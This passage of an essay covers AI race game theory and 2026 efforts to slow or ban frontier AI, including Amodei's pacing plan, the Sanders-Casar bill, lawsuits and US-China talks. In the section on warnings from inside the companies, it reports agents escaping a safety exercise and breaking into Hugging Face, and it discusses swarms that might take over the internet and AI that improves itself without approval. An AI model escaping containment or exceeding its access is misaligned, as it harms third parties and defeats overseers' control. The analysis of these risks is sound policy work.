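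In the RAND model, both countries view the downsides the same way, although Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may disagree. A successionist leader would break this assumption. Such a leader also fits poorly into *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which assumes that states are rational and put survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should also see that racing for it invites war and loss of control. Rivals who care about survival would then face a trust problem, as in the stag hunt. But someone who doesn't mind whether humanity survives could accept the whole argument about the danger and still race.

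Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow disaster to be much worse than losing to a rival. They assume that an AI built by a racing country has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. If two bitter rivals are equally capable and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely | What the countries do |
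|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Both pause if they trust each other |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever the other does |

When one country is far enough ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check the algebra.

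Roussel and colleagues leave to future work the case where the two countries disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Their formulas suggest that if one country rated it at 10 and an equally capable rival rated it at zero, the first would pause and the second would race. The second would win about 82 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced. The first country would be making a large sacrifice to lower the risk by three percentage points, and its voters might not accept that for long.

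In these models, a catastrophe hurts everyone, but in the race studied in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), only the winner faces the risk it has built up. Each round, a company moves forward 1 step by developing safely or 1.5 by developing unsafely, and the unsafe choice always brings a larger immediate reward. This setup describes a company risking its own reputation better than one risking humanity's future.

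A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that risks which build up as the race goes on could create conditions for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race, so it may never gain the lead it hopes for.

### States with different doctrines

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort experts by what they expect advanced AI to do. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect that the first country to build superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power over all the others. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect humans to lose control, probably for good. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the system of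 states. "Replacement" here means automating jobs, not succession.

Three governments could fear losing control equally, with D = 100, and still choose differently because they hold different doctrines. A government that holds the dominance doctrine might value winning alone at 100 instead of 10. Racing alone would then be worth 40 even with a 30 per cent risk of losing control, so it would race. A government that holds the extinction doctrine and puts that risk at 90 per cent would pause if it saw even a 1 per cent chance of its rival pausing. A government that holds the replacement doctrine would put the risk near zero and treat AI like any other profitable industry.

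Amadori and colleagues warn that governments with different expectations of AI could come into conflict. A government that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate the world might go to extreme lengths to stop a rival's AI programme, and a rival that expects AI to bring only automation would see this as an unprovoked attack. Threats meant to enforce a pause could therefore start a war if the other side didn't understand their purpose.

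None of the three doctrines covers a government that expects humans to lose control and accepts it. Such a government would share the extinction doctrine's forecast, but it might race as if it held the dominance doctrine. Several of the experts also hold parts of more than one doctrine, so a negotiator couldn't infer a government's plans from its forecast alone.

Some people accept losing control because they think controlling AI is wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. The paper defines control as being able to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could give up direct command of an AI and still control their own lives. One group could also lose control while another kept it.

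This is a problem for the game, which treats losing control as a single event. A company might be happy for AI to run every power station but horrified if people could no longer decide what the electricity was for. Two governments could sign the same promise to "keep control" and mean different things by it. They would find it easier to check a limit on computing power.

### Talent, advice and backlash

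The game takes the developers and their beliefs as given, but successionists may also influence who works for each developer. If people who dread losing control refuse to work for a racing company, the remaining staff will be more comfortable with the risk. The effect may be small. In a laboratory of 1,000 people where 50 are successionists, if 300 others left, the successionists' share would rise from 5 to 7 per cent, and the company would have fewer staff for the race. The departures would matter more if they included most of the staff who test models for danger.

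Advisers could have influence out of proportion to their number. A president with D = 100 who thinks the risk is 10 per cent would join a pause, but would race if an adviser persuaded her that it was 5 per cent. The adviser wouldn't have to mention succession or even believe in it, since someone who sincerely thought the risk was low would give the same advice. The president would do better to ask several advisers for their evidence than to ask about their philosophy.

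Open successionism could help a pause by provoking a backlash. Voters who hear a technologist say that humans should make way for AI may demand tougher rules, which would give companies and politicians more to lose by racing. The backlash could help a pause more than the speaker's own company could hinder it. It would help less if voters in only one country were angry, or if one party took up the cause and the other opposed it for that reason.

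Provocative speech can also make rivals more aggressive. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström study an extremist who knows what his country's leader privately wants and makes a public statement. If each side is more inclined to fight when it expects the other to, a hawkish extremist can make both sides more aggressive, even though everyone knows his views. A technologist close to the White House who declared that America would build humanity's successor might persuade Chinese leaders that a pause was hopeless. American leaders, expecting China to race, would then have a reason to race too. A podcaster with no access to the president who said the same thing should worry Chinese leaders much less, but could anger American voters just as much.

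## What attempts to slow or ban frontier AI show

Since 2023, campaigners, AI researchers, members of Congress and nonprofit groups have all tried to slow or stop frontier AI. Their opponents have talked about China, the companies' motives, fears they consider exaggerated and the harm that regulation might do. No prominent opponent seems to have argued publicly that AI should succeed humanity. If belief in succession were a major obstacle, some of them would probably have defended it.

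### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but many other technology leaders disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The laboratories did not pause, and that July Musk announced his own AI company.

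Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak. They couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he thought researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This objection is about the timing of a pause, and someone who wanted humans to stay in control forever could have made it. But governments could have used the time to write laws, and Amodei now counts public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. He also had a commercial reason to carry on, since Anthropic released its first Claude model in the same month as the letter.

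### Warnings from inside the companies

By 2026, people at the leading companies were asking for help to slow down. Quartz reported that in June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a way for developers and governments to jointly slow or briefly pause frontier development. They thought AI might soon be able to design its own successors. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that in July employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

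According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics replied that the signatories wanted regulations that suited their employers, were showing off their virtue or were naive about China. Others asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop on its own.

The danger became easier to picture when more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they were looking for answers to their assignment. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety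 slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but he thought Anthropic was trying its best. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried,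 according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Coxon's resignation is better evidence than any forecast that he dreads the outcome, because he gave up a job over it.

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying that the Chinese wouldn't pause and that if they pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Other critics thought the companies were trying to raise their valuations by exaggerating the power of their products. Neither objection implies that humans should make way for AI.

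### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had two new reasons to slow down: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet, using a vast network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

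Under Amodei's plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately, but he didn't propose to stop training models.

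Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed the evaluators but wanted many companies and countries to have a say.

David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. This is a fair reply to a company that says it wants to stop but keeps going. However, a company that stops alone may lose its customers to the others, and competition law may forbid the companies from agreeing to stop together. Amodei had asked for government help with this problem, while Altman thought companies could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

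Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest companies of wanting to form a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. But he wants regulation and thinks the existing race is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He and Sacks both distrusted Amodei's motives, but they would disagree about what the government should do.

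Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX", according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, and said that the only protection AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he nevertheless signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The accord adopted part of Amodei's first step, but none of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

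The companies did slow down somewhat. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, and by mid-September had reportedly put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators. But in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He also proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself.

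### A permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to go much further. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office calls the penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

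Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence before introducing their bill. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any AI that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced covered AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

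The change matters because the early definition might have covered a model that equals a good accountant, translator and programmer but threatens no one. The later definition may still be too broad. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in a November 2026 headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. A court would have to decide how many domains count as "most", and whether to compare the AI with an average person or an expert.

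The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

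The day before the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said. He was using the word to mean AI in general, though a successionist could have said the same thing. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he had told officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and he seemed unaware that the new term already had a meaning.

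Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, doubted that China would limit itself just because America did. Casar answered that he wanted a treaty with China that each side could verify. He also argued that an American pause would slow China even without one, because Chinese companies train their models on American ones. This second answer is weaker, since Chinese companies could keep improving their models by other means, and a long enough pause would let them catch up.

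The bill has not become law. By November, according to the same Reason article, Casar was calling a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The original bill already included a similar provision, but a separate measure could attract people who reject a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei's proposed speed limits have much the same purpose.

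This narrower law would be hard to write. An engineer who asks an AI to find a mistake in training code is using AI to build better AI, and nobody seems to want to make that a crime. At the other extreme, an AI could choose the experiments, train the next model and approve its release without any human involvement. Most AI research now falls in between. A law could require a person to understand and approve each important decision.

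### The lawsuits

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They asked the court to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

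The plaintiffs' case rests on California's law against unfair competition, which also covers unlawful business practices. They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). California law also prevents a developer from escaping responsibility by saying that its AI acted on its own. The plaintiffs say the companies have already harmed them, because they had to divert money from other work to address the dangers of AI.

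The plaintiffs quote the companies' own warnings as evidence. Anthropic, for example, had told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. These warnings make it awkward for the companies to deny the danger in court. But if the plaintiffs win, executives may stop voicing such fears.

The order would also be hard to apply. If a new model were better than the old one at writing software but worse at biology, a judge would have to decide whether it was more capable. And the order would bind only the five defendants, so it would not stop a company in China or a new American competitor.

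Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, so their early response gives no evidence of their views on succession. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June, mostly over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI and asked for a ban on its developing self-improving models unless it could ensure that the models shared human values.

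### The opponents' reasons

The table compares the reasons people have given for opposing a slowdown, or particular plans for one. It includes Guillaume Verdon's objections to regulation and to a joint pause. The last column shows what might persuade someone who sincerely held each view.

| Reason | Who gave it | What might persuade them |
|---|---|---|
| China would pull ahead | Bessent, Guthrie, Trump | A commitment from China that Americans could check |
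| The companies want rules that favour them | Sacks, Gomez | Rules written and enforced by someone else |
| The danger is exaggerated | Trump | A serious accident or stronger evidence |
| Regulation does more harm than good | Trump, Verdon | A simple, limited law |
| Both countries would cheat | Verdon | Reliable inspections |
| AI should succeed humanity | Nobody in these disputes | Perhaps only a penalty |

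The objection about China is politically the most powerful of these, because it applies to every American attempt. But Bessent and Trump seem to make different arguments. Bessent said that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, so a credible Chinese promise ought to interest him. Trump has said that America is at least a year ahead and should stay there. He might refuse to pause even if China agreed, though a pause that froze both countries would preserve America's lead.

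Profit is hard to place in the table because hardly anyone gives it as their own reason. Critics accuse AI companies of supporting regulation for profit, but the companies also have a financial reason to resist any law that delays their products. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that laboratories emphasised security problems because they wanted to sell security products. A slowdown might leave Nvidia's chips unsold, so his motives deserve the same suspicion.

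Doubt about the risk and distrust of regulation are separate objections to slowing AI. A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away might have no objection to banning it now, since they would expect the ban to block nothing for decades. A libertarian who thinks the danger is real might still oppose a federal department with the power to inspect every large computer. The Trump administration opposes a general slowdown. Yet in June its Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, and one of them later returned in a limited form with more safeguards.

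### Influence behind closed doors

The public record doesn't include what people say to officials in private. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. This is evidence of quiet lobbying, but commercial interest is enough to explain it.

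A successionist who wanted to stop a pause would have a much better chance of persuading a senator by saying that China will cheat than by saying that humans should make way for AI. Verdon made this kind of objection to a joint pause, though he may have sincerely believed it.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that none of the opponents are successionists. If 4 out of 40 prominent opponents were successionists, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of saying so in public, the chance that none of them would say so is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

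Lawsuits could produce better evidence. The Anthropic slide about a utopia under a "god in a box" came out during litigation, and if the nonprofits' case goes far enough, their lawyers may be able to demand other internal documents. But hidden successionists aren't needed to explain why the attempts have failed so far, because the president opposed a slowdown, his party controlled Congress, and the companies were competing for enormous profits.

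### Whether the supporters can agree

People who fear unemployment, moral decline, corporate power or extinction can support the same measure for different reasons. The November lawsuit brought together online safety groups and consumer advocates. Florida's case began with chatbots and children and grew into a request for control over new models. People can agree more easily on asking a judge to stop a company than on the rules under which it could start again.

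Of these groups, people who fear extinction would benefit most from a freeze on more capable models. An office worker could still lose her job to an existing model, and a son could keep the AI girlfriend his father worries about. Someone who fears corporate power might dislike the freeze because it would keep the leading companies ahead.

A halt to new data centres might unite more of these groups. Sanders and Steve Bannon have both campaigned against data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill to stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a law protecting workers, privacy, civil rights and the future of humanity. That list could cover each group's main complaint. The groups might still disagree about whether a law did enough, because one that satisfied the unions could fail to reduce the danger of extinction. Developers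 could also keep improving their models with the computers they already have.

Supporters of a slowdown have already split over how far it should go. When Sanders introduced his bill, eleven days after Amodei's essay, he said that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Amodei wants to reach very powerful AI eventually because he believes it could cure most major diseases. Many people who signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* could take either side, since they asked for a conditional prohibition, though a permanent ban would be harder to reconcile with that request.

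They also disagree about who should oversee AI. Amodei would begin with evaluators inside the companies, while Casar rejects relying on company-paid auditors and wants a federal agency like those that oversee nuclear technology. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks a few laboratories can't make AI safe in secret and wants more openness. That could help outsiders find faults, but a pause would be harder to enforce if anyone could download a powerful model and improve it.

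A ban on recursive self-improvement may have the best chance of keeping the supporters united. Casar wants one, Amodei has proposed something close to it, and eight states have asked courts for a conditional version. It wouldn't satisfy people whose main concern is unemployment, but it would require little of them. The companies would have the most to lose, especially OpenAI, which plans to build an automated researcher.

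### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. In Washington in September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent later said the two countries expected to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

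The leaders met again in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military actions by itself. Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Human involvement might not amount to control if, for example, an officer has only ten seconds to approve a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands.

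Xi has repeatedly endorsed human control of AI. At the White House he called for AI development to be "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reporting similar words from Shenzhen. These statements count against the idea that China's government officially favours succession. But Xi didn't say which humans should have control, and a government that used AI to watch its citizens more closely could also claim to be keeping AI under human control.

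Some Chinese experts have been more specific. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, several Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a statement with Western colleagues on limits that AI should never cross. One was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to what Casar and Amodei now want. But the Chinese signatories chose to attend a meeting about AI safety, so they may be more worried than most Chinese researchers.

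The pragmatists Jasmine Sun met in China expected AI to arrive regardless. They might accept safety rules that impose little burden and still doubt that a pause would work. Bessent's belief that nobody can risk stopping is just as fatalistic.

Both governments therefore say they want human control, yet each suspects the other of using safety to gain an advantage. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. They had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had written that pacing could work without sacrificing America's lead, and he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. A joint slowdown on those terms is less attractive to China because it would have to stay behind.

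Those chip restrictions could still make a pause easier to enforce, because a country without enough chips can't secretly train the largest models. China might accept limits on computing power more readily if they applied equally to American companies. Such limits would require inspectors or some other way for each side to check the other's data centres.

Trump has so far ruled out slowing AI development. After the September summit he said that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to its rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said people had to be careful with it. The new channel would let Washington warn Beijing if an American system escaped, but it wouldn't let either government check whether the other was training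 a more powerful one.
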